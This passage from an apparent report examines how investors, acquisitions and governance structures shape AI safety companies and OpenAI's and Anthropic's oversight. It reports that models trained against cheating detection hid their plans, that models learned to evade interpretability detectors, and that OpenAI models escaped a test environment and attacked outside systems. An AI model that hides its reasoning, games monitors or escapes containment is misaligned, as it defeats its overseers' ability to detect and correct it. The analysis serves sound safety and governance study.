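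In its first demonstration, Goodfire cut a model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by half. Its researchers built a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it is making something up. They used the probe to interrupt the model as it wrote, so that it could correct itself, and to provide rewards during training. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the interruptions accounted for a lot of the improvement, so the halving is weaker evidence for the training method than it first appears.

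In a gentler approach, Goodfire changes the training data instead of rewarding the model for satisfying a detector. Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

### Can a training target still work as a test?

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model. If a developer has trained the model to pass that check, it may no longer work.

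Suppose a model gives 1,000 deceptive answers and a detector flags 900 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid setting off the detector, and the number of flags falls to 90. The model may now deceive only 100 times, with the detector still catching 90%. Or it may still deceive 1,000 times, in ways that the detector catches only 9% of the time. The developer sees 90 flags in both cases and can't tell which has happened without some other measure of deception.

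OpenAI's researchers found a version of this problem when they penalized a model for having plans to cheat on tasks in its written reasoning. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, the model cheated less at first, then began cheating more again but no longer wrote down its plans. Labenz noted that Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique."

In the hallucination work, Goodfire tried to prevent this by attaching the probe to a frozen copy of the model. The probe didn't read the internal activity of the model in training, so that model couldn't escape detection by rearranging it. It could avoid detection only by making fewer things up or by using wording that got past the probe on the copy, and making fewer things up was apparently easier. The result held through billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model.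 Goodfire could also check the answers with another AI that searched the web. There is no comparable way to check for deception, because a search can't reveal what a model was trying to do.

McGrath and Balsam did not claim to have solved the problem. Balsam said the safety group FAR.AI had found setups in which models learned to hide from the detector. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should use these methods on a frontier training run yet. He would first want evidence that auditors could still find a model's problems as well as before. Balsam would not recommend the methods for making a model less deceptive, and accepted that they might never be suitable for that.

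For the longer term, McGrath suggests using different interpretability techniques for training and testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer has time for a slow and thorough examination before release. He calls all such solutions hypothetical. He also notes that any shared assumptions about how models store information would limit how independent the two sets of tools can be. Training that caused one set to give misleading results might do the same to the other.

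Balsam also argued that Goodfire has a commercial incentive not to make models impossible to monitor, because monitoring is one of its products. That gives Goodfire a reason to avoid failures customers would notice, such as a broken hallucination monitor, but much less reason to worry about a deception detector that stopped working unnoticed.

Researchers who defend this kind of work point out that all training pushes a model toward some imperfect measure of good behavior. They see no reason to assume, without evidence, that measures taken inside the model are more dangerous than measures of what it says. Training on internal measures might even teach a model things that training on its outward behavior can't, such as behaving well when nobody is watching. And if these methods do ruin detectors, it would be better to learn that on small models before a developer uses the methods on a large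 one.

Their critics reply that developers won't wait for the evidence. A competitive company will probably use a method that appears to stop cheating unless someone has already shown that it backfires. This objection applies more to selling the method than to studying it. Published experiments on small models seem well worth doing, and the risk comes mainly from selling the method to a frontier developer before anyone has tested whether independent detectors still work after it is used.

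Researchers also disagree about how much of a test interpretability provides today. In October, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that models may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If Hilton is right, interpretability doesn't yet provide much of a test for Goodfire to spoil, but Goodfire's proposal to train with some tools and test with others is also far from working.

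### Drift or a disagreement about method?

Goodfire now says its mission is to "build the next generation of safe and powerful AI," which sounds more like a developer's goal than its 2024 wording about catastrophic risks. But the company promised from the beginning to build tools for editing models, and shaping what a model learns is a reasonable extension of that.

Interpretability researchers also change direction without pressure from customers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical safety problems directly. That team doesn't depend on selling its tools, so a similar change at Goodfire isn't by itself evidence of commercial pressure.

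Secrecy is a better reason for concern. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire was withholding some details of its training methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they might be dangerous, and that this made him uncomfortable as a scientist. Both reasons are understandable, but outsiders need those details to judge whether the methods damage detectors, and a company can't easily tell which motive is behind its own decisions to withhold them.

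Goodfire's work for OpenAI brings the question closer to frontier models. The published description covers monitoring and debugging, and doesn't say that the detectors will provide rewards in training. But if researchers adjust the training data whenever an alarm goes off and keep whichever version sets off the fewest alarms, they are still selecting for models that the detectors miss, though much more slowly than if the detectors provided rewards.

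McGrath's own standard can be used to judge what Goodfire does next. If Goodfire shows that auditors can still find hidden problems, and does so before selling this kind of training to frontier developers, its dispute with critics is about method. Selling the training first would look like mission drift, as would signing a contract that kept failures secret. The public evidence so far is consistent with either a dispute about method or drift.

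### Regulation, insurance and procurement

Laws, insurers and large customers could make buyers care about losses they would otherwise leave to other people. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund has backed Apollo and other safety companies, is optimistic about markets. He argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety won't grow large enough through philanthropy or regulation alone. He compares it to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible, and to air travel, which people use because they trust it.

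Even so, he doubts that purely profit-driven companies will solve the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, and says these require public investment and international cooperation. Air travel supports his caution, because governments did a great deal to create the market in which airlines sell safety. Crashes are public, official investigators publish the causes, and an airline can't fly without meeting regulators' standards.

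A law could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what they can afford. In the earlier example, the developer could pay no more than $5 billion, so a test that cost $8 million was worth only $2.5 million to it. If the law also required the developer to carry $20 billion of insurance, the same test would be worth $10 million to its insurer, which would then have reason to insist on it.

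The AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for AI agents, according to Ralston. Insurers are well placed to judge which tools prevent common losses. If clients who used one prompt-injection test made half as many claims as clients who used another, an insurer would notice and could charge the first group less. No such record of claims exists for catastrophes, however, and insurers often cap or exclude losses they can't estimate. Unless the law required insurance to cover extreme risks, it would probably increase demand mainly for the tools that already sell well.

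Rules can also lead buyers to want only a certificate. Suppose an insurer cuts a client's premium from $1 million to $600,000 if the client has passed any recognized test. A careful test costs $300,000 and a lenient one $50,000. After paying for the test, the client saves $100,000 with the careful one and $350,000 with the lenient one, so careful testers lose business. Gujarat's court-ordered audits worked much like this. An insurer would eventually stop accepting lenient certificates if it kept paying claims to clients who held them, but a regulator that checked only whether the document existed would not have that reason to stop.

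Vague commitments leave the same loophole. OpenAI said its November pilots fulfilled commitments it had made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible even though the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Until standards exist, a developer can keep a promise to admit evaluators and still decide how much they see.

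Large customers could ask for test results instead of certificates. A government agency buying a monitor for coding agents could have the most capable model available attempt 200 acts of sabotage, without telling the sellers what the acts were. If a monitor caught 150, the agency would know that it detects about 75% of such attempts, give or take 6 percentage points. Repeating the test every year with new attempts and the newest model would favor sellers whose tools keep working as models improve. Hobbhahn's argument depends on tools doing this, and ordinary customers rarely check whether they do.

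The agency would need skilled staff to run these tests, and one agency's contract might not cover the cost of the seller's extra work. If several large buyers agreed to rely on the same results, it could become worthwhile for sellers to pay engineers to work on catching hidden sabotage.

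## What do investors change?

Investors buy part of a company and hope to sell their shares for more later. As part owners, they can pressure a safety company to become a different kind of business even when its customers want exactly what its mission needs.

### How venture capital works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension plans, endowments and wealthy people, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. A fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers spend the first few years choosing companies and then have to turn the shares into cash, usually by selling each company to a larger one or listing it on a stock exchange. A company that takes money in a fund's third year therefore has about seven years to reach a sale or listing. Managers can often get a year or two more, but they need good results to show when they raise their next fund.

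Most young companies return little or nothing to their investors, so a few very large successes have to pay for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $4 million into each of 25 companies and aims to turn its $100 million into $300 million. By the time of a sale, it owns 15% of each company. If 22 companies fail and two sell for $100 million each, the fund receives $30 million. The last company has to sell for $1.8 billion to bring in the other $270 million.

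Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take their money back before founders and staff receive anything from a sale. Suppose investors paid $20 million for 40% of a company. If it sells for $25 million, they take $20 million and leave $5 million for everyone else. If it sells for $100 million, they make more by converting to ordinary shares and taking 40%. Any price from $20 million to $50 million earns them the same $20 million. Within that range, they have little reason to wait for a better offer, even if the founders want to find a buyer who cares about the mission.

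Investors also get a say in decisions. The firm that leads a funding round often takes a board seat, and preferred shareholders can usually veto a sale or the creation of new kinds of shares. Many agreements include a "drag-along" right, which lets a specified majority force the remaining shareholders to join a sale.

Money from investors also has advantages for a safety company. If the company fails, it doesn't have to repay them as it would a bank, and investors expect it to lose money for years while it builds something. The cash can make it easier to refuse a bad contract.

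### A good testing company can be a bad investment

A company that tests AI models carefully, takes in $20 million a year and makes a profit of $2 million might sell for $40 million. The fund's 15% would be worth $6 million, 1.5 times what it invested. If that took eight years, the return would be about 5% a year. Even if all 25 of the fund's companies did this well, the fund would end up with $150 million, half its target.

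Suppose the testing company could switch to general security software, with a 5% chance of becoming worth $1.8 billion and a 95% chance of collapse. The switch would be worth $90 million on average, more than twice as much as steady testing. The fund can afford the gamble because it owns shares in 24 other companies, but the founders have only this one. If it collapsed, the public would also lose a careful tester.

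Actual sales often fall between these extremes. The security company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, a red-teaming firm that had raised more than $40 million, according to its investor Paladin Capital Group. A fund that had invested $4 million and owned 15% at the sale would have received $27 million. That is a good return, but less than a tenth of what the imaginary fund needs.

Investors don't always want an early sale. When OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for about four times its February 2026 valuation, Goodfire said no. Investors' hope of a very large return can keep a company independent for as long as that hope lasts.

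### OpenAI's investors gain ordinary shares

OpenAI's history shows how investors can gain rights over an organization that began as a charity, although OpenAI needs far more capital than a company that sells safety tools. From its founding in 2015 until 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit with donors and no shareholders.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The terms gave investors a chance at large profits but very little formal control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. Investors had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their stake. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, and those members could not vote on payouts.

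OpenAI's investors had more informal power than formal power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired CEO Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on that board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and he was back in charge within a week.

As OpenAI grew, the cap became a constraint. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, the first investors would reach their limit at a valuation of $300 billion. The actual threshold would be somewhat higher, because OpenAI had since issued more shares, which diluted the early stakes. Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

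In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have owned some of the shares and run charitable programs. Investors would have gained shares with no limit on returns, in a company the nonprofit no longer controlled.

In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Investors could still expect ordinary shares, because OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on their returns.

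OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and Microsoft received about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 but gave up its exclusive cloud rights.

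Investors had also used their money to push for the new structure. Days earlier, the Japanese investment company SoftBank had reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that it complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

Whether the nonprofit came out ahead financially depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. In a simplified example, investors put in $10 billion and their returns are capped at 20 times that amount, so they get the first $200 billion and the nonprofit gets the rest. The table compares this arrangement with a plain 26% stake.

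| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $520 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI does fairly well, and much worse if it does spectacularly well. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), emphasized the first possibility, writing that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives." The nonprofit's critics worry more about the second, because the cap was meant for a future in which one company captured an enormous share of the world's wealth. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, but it pays out only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares,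 the company would then have to be worth over $5 trillion.

OpenAI's foundation held $167 billion in December 2026, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March it had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its assets.

### Did OpenAI's safety work change?

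A change in who owns the profits doesn't by itself show that OpenAI does less or worse safety work. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, published the most detailed public review and found some evidence that the nonprofit still restrains the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI also paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability.

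The evidence against OpenAI comes mainly from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those tests. Not For Private Gain also found that OpenAI had not updated its main safety framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year, and had published a weaker one in May 2026 to comply with new laws.

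Reports about staffing are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

These failures are serious, but the restructuring didn't necessarily cause them. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside systems in 2026, although OpenAI's incident was arguably the worst. Anthropic has been a PBC from the start, and Meta is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI had also been under commercial pressure for years before it restructured. In May 2024, seventeen months before the restructuring, it dissolved its superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. As with CareFirst, a comparison that starts on the date of the legal change would miss any earlier changes.

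*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, concludes that a year of OpenAI's behavior proves it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit. That goes too far, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if it had kept the cap. OpenAI could allow a better judgment by publishing, for each year since 2019, the share of its computing power that went to safety research, the number of days testers had with each model, and every release it delayed for safety reasons. If those figures worsened faster after October 2025 than before, investors' new rights would be a plausible cause.

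### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Investors can also change a safety company by selling it. The founders may keep their promises for years and then sell the company to an owner who had not made those promises.

Promptfoo began as a spare-time project of Ian Webster, who led a team building AI products at the chat service Discord. Its software automatically attacks a company's AI application by simulating a hostile user, analyzes which attacks succeed and why, and uses the results to design better ones. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Promptfoo launched commercially in 2024 with $5 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July 2025 it raised $18.4 million in a round led by Insight Partners. That round valued the company at $86 million, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune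 500 Enterprises*.

Eight months later, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo. The companies did not disclose the price, which would have had to be about $258 million for investors in the 2025 round to triple their money. By then Promptfoo had only 23 staff, but more than 350,000 developers had used its software, according to Webster and D'Angelo. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

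The software has so far stayed open source and compatible with other companies' models, as the founders promised. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was closing its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo to its users. In November the software still had its permissive MIT license, and its latest release was from October 25, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). The free edition allows up to 10,000 test attacks a month.

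The license provides some lasting protection. Anyone may copy, change or sell the released code, and OpenAI can't revoke that permission. If OpenAI neglected the project, outsiders could continue their own version. But attacks go out of date as models improve, and the people who know the software best now work for OpenAI. An outside version might also lack the specialized models that Promptfoo uses to generate attacks.

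Promptfoo has always been a company selling to businesses, so its sale to OpenAI isn't a case of a charity drifting from its mission. Its aim was to help developers release secure AI, and it can probably help more of them as part of OpenAI, but the public lost an independent tester.

### Can Promptfoo still test OpenAI and its rivals?

Promptfoo's ownership matters fairly little to a business checking its own chatbot, because the business runs the test itself and can read the code and inspect each successful attack. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and says evaluations run on the user's own machine. A crude attempt to favor OpenAI would be easy to discover.

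A subtle bias would be harder to find. OpenAI decides which attacks Promptfoo's developers work on and how quickly the software supports a competitor's new model. The developers might just spend more time on weaknesses that OpenAI's customers complain about. A buyer could test for this by keeping the March 2026 version and running it alongside the current one on the same models. Suppose the old version breaks both OpenAI's model and a rival's in 100 of 1,000 attempts. If the new version breaks the rival's model 120 times and OpenAI's only 60, the tool has become worse at breaking OpenAI's model.

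OpenAI could also gain an advantage without anyone altering the tool. If it trains its models to resist Promptfoo's attacks, they will score well on Promptfoo but may be no safer against other attacks. Rivals can do the same with the public code, but OpenAI can see new attacks before their release. Comparing results from a different tool would help, but two of the best-known alternatives, garak and PyRIT, come from Nvidia and Microsoft, which have their own interests in how AI models perform. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a better check.

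A public ranking that used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI with Anthropic would deserve little trust unless an independent group chose and ran the attacks. Under the AEF-1 standard, Promptfoo's staff could not count as independent evaluators of OpenAI, however honest they were.

Since November 2025, larger companies have also bought or agreed to buy three of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index lists. The buyers are the security companies Zscaler and CrowdStrike and the software company Anaconda, none of which is a frontier developer. They are less likely than a frontier developer to want favorable results for a particular model, but they may steer the products toward their existing customers. OpenAI has held early talks to buy the security firm Trail of Bits, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

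### Investors put money into Vals and Alice

In August 2026, investors made two large investments in companies that test AI. One was in Vals AI, which measures how well models do professional work. It raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. The company reported that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025.

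Andreessen Horowitz, which had earlier backed Promptfoo, led the round. In *Investing in Vals*, its partners Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that "every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper," and compare Vals to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Underwriters Laboratories. The rating agency comparison isn't entirely reassuring, since Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began charging the companies it rated. Vals's customers will want accurate scores if most of its growth comes from businesses choosing between models, but its incentives will be closer to those of the rating agencies if most of it comes from model developers.

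Vals protects its tests in ways that safety evaluators could copy. It keeps some test questions private and limits how often anyone can run them, so that developers can't easily train models to pass. It also replaces tests that have become too easy. But the tests Li and colleagues describe measure whether a model can do legal research, analyze financial documents or build a working application. They help a buyer judge how useful a model is, not whether it deceives its operators.

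The new investors paid $40 million for about 10% of Vals, which valued it at about $400 million. If Vals became a respected, profitable tester and sold for that same amount in 2033, they would only get their money back. To earn ten times their investment, they would need Vals to be worth $4 billion, or more if it issues new shares before then. Vals could try to reach that by testing more kinds of work. It could also sell developers the data and advice they need to score better, but selling these would make it much less independent.

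Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, is closer to safety work. It spent years tracking fraud, extremism and other abuse online, and now attacks AI models before release to find their weaknesses. Alice (2026) announced that it had raised $140 million, that its annual recurring revenue was approaching $100 million, and that it worked with eight of the ten leading AI labs, including Anthropic and Google. By comparison, Apollo's first two large philanthropic grants came to about $3.7 million. Investors can give red teaming far more money than charity has.

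Apax Digital, which led the round, will join Alice's board. Dina (2026) points out in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that another investor, SentinelOne, is a security company that sells to some of the same customers as Alice. Such a shareholder might want Alice to succeed as a partner, or might later want to buy it.

Alice's customers have good reason to want strong attacks, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can embarrass them within days of a model's release. The public doesn't necessarily learn what Alice finds. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, cited confidentiality when he declined to tell Bloomberg which models it had tested. Alice does publish some research, including a November report that half of the outputs from 14 image-generation models were unsafe when it gave them hostile prompts, and that high refusal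 rates could hide this. So a company that sells to developers can still publish unwelcome results about the industry, although publishing a damaging report on a named client is harder.

### Do sympathetic investors remove the pressure?

Some investors would accept a smaller return for a safer company. Apollo had more offers than it could take for its seed round, so it could choose its investors, several of whom have a particular interest in AI safety. They could support Apollo if it turned down a lucrative contract that would compromise its evaluations. They may also understand why it spends money on scheming research that no customer has asked for.

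Even a sympathetic fund usually has its own investors, whom it must pay by a set date. In 2019, OpenAI described its early backers, who included a charitable foundation, as "mission-aligned" and "impact-focused." Six years later, it needed more money than they could provide, so SoftBank was able to make $22.5 billion conditional on a new corporate structure.

The same thing can happen gradually at a small company. Suppose a safety company sells 20% of its shares to sympathetic seed investors. It then raises three more rounds, each time issuing new shares that make up 20% of the company after the round.

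| | After the seed round | After one more round | After two more | After three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| Sympathetic seed investors | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| Later investors | 0% | 20% | 36% | 49% |

At the end, the founders, staff and seed investors together still own just over half of the company. But preferred shareholders often vote as a separate group on whether to approve a sale, and the seed investors would have about 17% of that group's votes, down from 100% at the start. They would still be sympathetic, but they could no longer decide whether the group blocked a sale.

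Later investors also buy at a higher price, so they need the company to grow further before they make a profit. If the seed investors bought at a valuation of $20 million and the last group at $1 billion, the seed investors would be delighted with a $600 million sale that disappointed the last group. The last group might block the sale, or demand faster growth from a company that had already done very well by its founders' standards.

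A company can avoid this by raising little money and living on its revenue, as many consultancies do. It can also ask the same sympathetic investors for more money, but their funds may be too small. Neither would be easy for Apollo, which became a company because it wanted to grow quickly. If Watcher's sales can't cover the large computing bills that Hobbhahn expects for automated safety research, Apollo will probably have to approach larger funds. The terms it gets will depend on how much cash it has left by then.

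## Which governance safeguards hold when money and mission conflict?

Founders who expect to need larger investors can try to protect the mission before those investors arrive. They can write a public purpose into the company's charter, reserve board seats for people who put that purpose first, or give control to an outside body. How well each safeguard works depends on what it forbids, who can enforce it and how easily someone could undo it.

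### Public benefit corporation status

Apollo, Goodfire, Luthien, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are all public benefit corporations (PBCs). In Delaware, that status forbids very little. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict.

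Suppose a public benefit corporation that tests models for deception moves most of its researchers to a more profitable chatbot product. Its directors could argue that a richer company will do more for safety later, and a court would probably accept that. The court would probably also accept a decision to keep the researchers on testing. The law therefore protects directors if they put the mission first but doesn't require them to. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that even this protection adds little, because directors of an ordinary corporation can usually defend caution as good for shareholders in the long run, and venture investors rarely sue founders.

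Shareholders of a private company can sue the board over this balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, 2% would be $30 billion of stock, but shareholders now need only $2 million worth. People harmed by one of Anthropic's models still can't bring this kind of case unless they own shares.

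Weiss notes that Delaware has no reported suits of this kind. Shareholders who won would rarely collect damages from directors, because Delaware companies can shield directors from paying for honest mistakes. The code treats a failure to balance as an honest mistake unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, using goals and standards its own board chooses. It doesn't have to publish the report. Its charter can require more, including public reports and outside certification, so a safety company could commit to giving outsiders the evidence they need to notice drift.

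Dropping public benefit corporation status has become easier in Delaware. The state once required a two-thirds vote for certain changes, according to an appendix in a 2021 guide for lawyers from AALS, an association of American law schools, but its current code does not. The board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can now remove the status as they would amend most other parts of the charter.

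Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, quietly gave up its status as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. It took on that status in April 2023 and ended it in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as one.

### Apollo's mission seats

A director whose board seat is reserved for defending the mission can object before a decision is final. Apollo Research has reserved the third seat on its three-seat board for such a director and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. Directors in these seats must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

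Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto. Without one, mission directors need other directors to vote with them. The table shows how many, assuming everyone votes and a tied vote fails.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Allies needed to block a decision | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

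A mission director would be weakest on a board of five. Apollo could easily reach that size after another funding round or two, since lead investors often take a seat. A sixth seat would let the two mission directors block a decision with one ally. But Apollo hasn't promised to expand to six, and a board that wanted to limit the mission directors' influence could stop at five.

Apollo also hasn't said who appoints and removes mission directors. If shareholders can replace Kokotajlo by an ordinary vote, investors who gain a majority could choose someone more agreeable who still counts as independent. The seat would be much harder to capture if only an outside charity could fill it. Apollo says it is still working on further safeguards.

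Adding a veto would be legally simple. Weiss points out that startups routinely give investors vetoes over matters such as dividends. A similar provision could require a mission director's consent before Apollo sold itself, dropped its PBC status or signed a contract that let a client suppress findings. Without a veto, Kokotajlo's main powers are to learn early what the company plans and to resign publicly if he disagrees. Resignation is a serious threat to a company whose customers rely on its reputation, but he can resign only once.

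### Luthien's founder shares

Luthien's charter also authorizes a mission director, elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" that Luthien compares to Anthropic's trust, but nobody holds the seat. The company has put off the appointment without setting a deadline, so that the structure can change as the company grows. While the seat is empty it provides no restraint, and it would probably be easy to abolish because no guardian exists to object.

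For now, Luthien relies on its two founders. Both have signed pledges committing them to the mission, and their shares carry seven votes each. If the founders own a fraction f of the company and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders' part of the vote is

7f / (7f + 1 − f) = 7f / (1 + 6f).

This is more than half whenever f is more than one eighth, or 12.5%.

| Founders' part of the shares | Founders' part of the votes |
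|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 12.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |

In the earlier example, where new shares made up 20% of the total after each funding round, the founders and staff lost their majority in the fourth round. If founders' shares carried seven votes each, founders diluted at that rate would keep a majority of votes through nine rounds and lose it in the tenth, when their stake fell to 11%. Issuing shares to employees would bring the loss of majority sooner in both cases.

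Investors can't outvote Luthien's founders, so the founders can insist on unprofitable research. This protects the mission only while they remain committed to it. They could use the same votes to drop Luthien's public benefit corporation status or support a sale to a frontier developer. Their pledges might deter them, but Luthien hasn't said who could enforce those pledges.

Founders can also disagree with each other. If two founders each own 15% of the shares and have 37.5% of the votes, the investors together have the other 25%. Either founder could then outvote the other by siding with the investors.

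### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to protect an AI company's mission from its shareholders, although Anthropic does not mainly sell safety tools. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust is an outside body whose special shares carry no right to profits but let it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect new trustees themselves.

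Anthropic's trust works mainly through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the charter before the share sale, found that the charter entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but gave it no direct veto over them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Both could be right if the trust stops decisions through its directors.

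The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it has a majority only while all four seats are filled. One became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October. Under the charter that loops read, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie between the trust's three remaining directors and the other three.

The new structure also gives the founders considerable power. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article, reports that a board committee can also challenge the trust's decisions on one designated seat of the four it fills. The committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and refer the decision to a vote of employees.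 KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee.

If employees sided with the founders, that director and the founders' three would make a majority of four. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This could protect the company from a badly chosen trust, but it may also give the final say to people who own a great deal of Anthropic stock.

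New shares would gradually dilute the votes of Luthien's founders, whereas Anthropic's founders hold a special share that keeps them at 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. That share disappears once most of them have left. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer can't replace them all at once.

It is less clear how shareholders could get rid of Anthropic's trust. The Future of Life Institute describes "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the arrangement. loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. Outsiders can't judge how secure the trust is without knowing how large a majority is needed to change it.

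A trustee who is barred from owning shares may still have other financial interests in the company, such as the prospect of a job there. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a required waiting period before taking such a job, like the ones some evaluators face, would make it easier to trust that it hadn't.

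### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce some of OpenAI's safeguards because they attached conditions to its 2025 restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), any sale of the company or change to its mission needs the approval of the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors.

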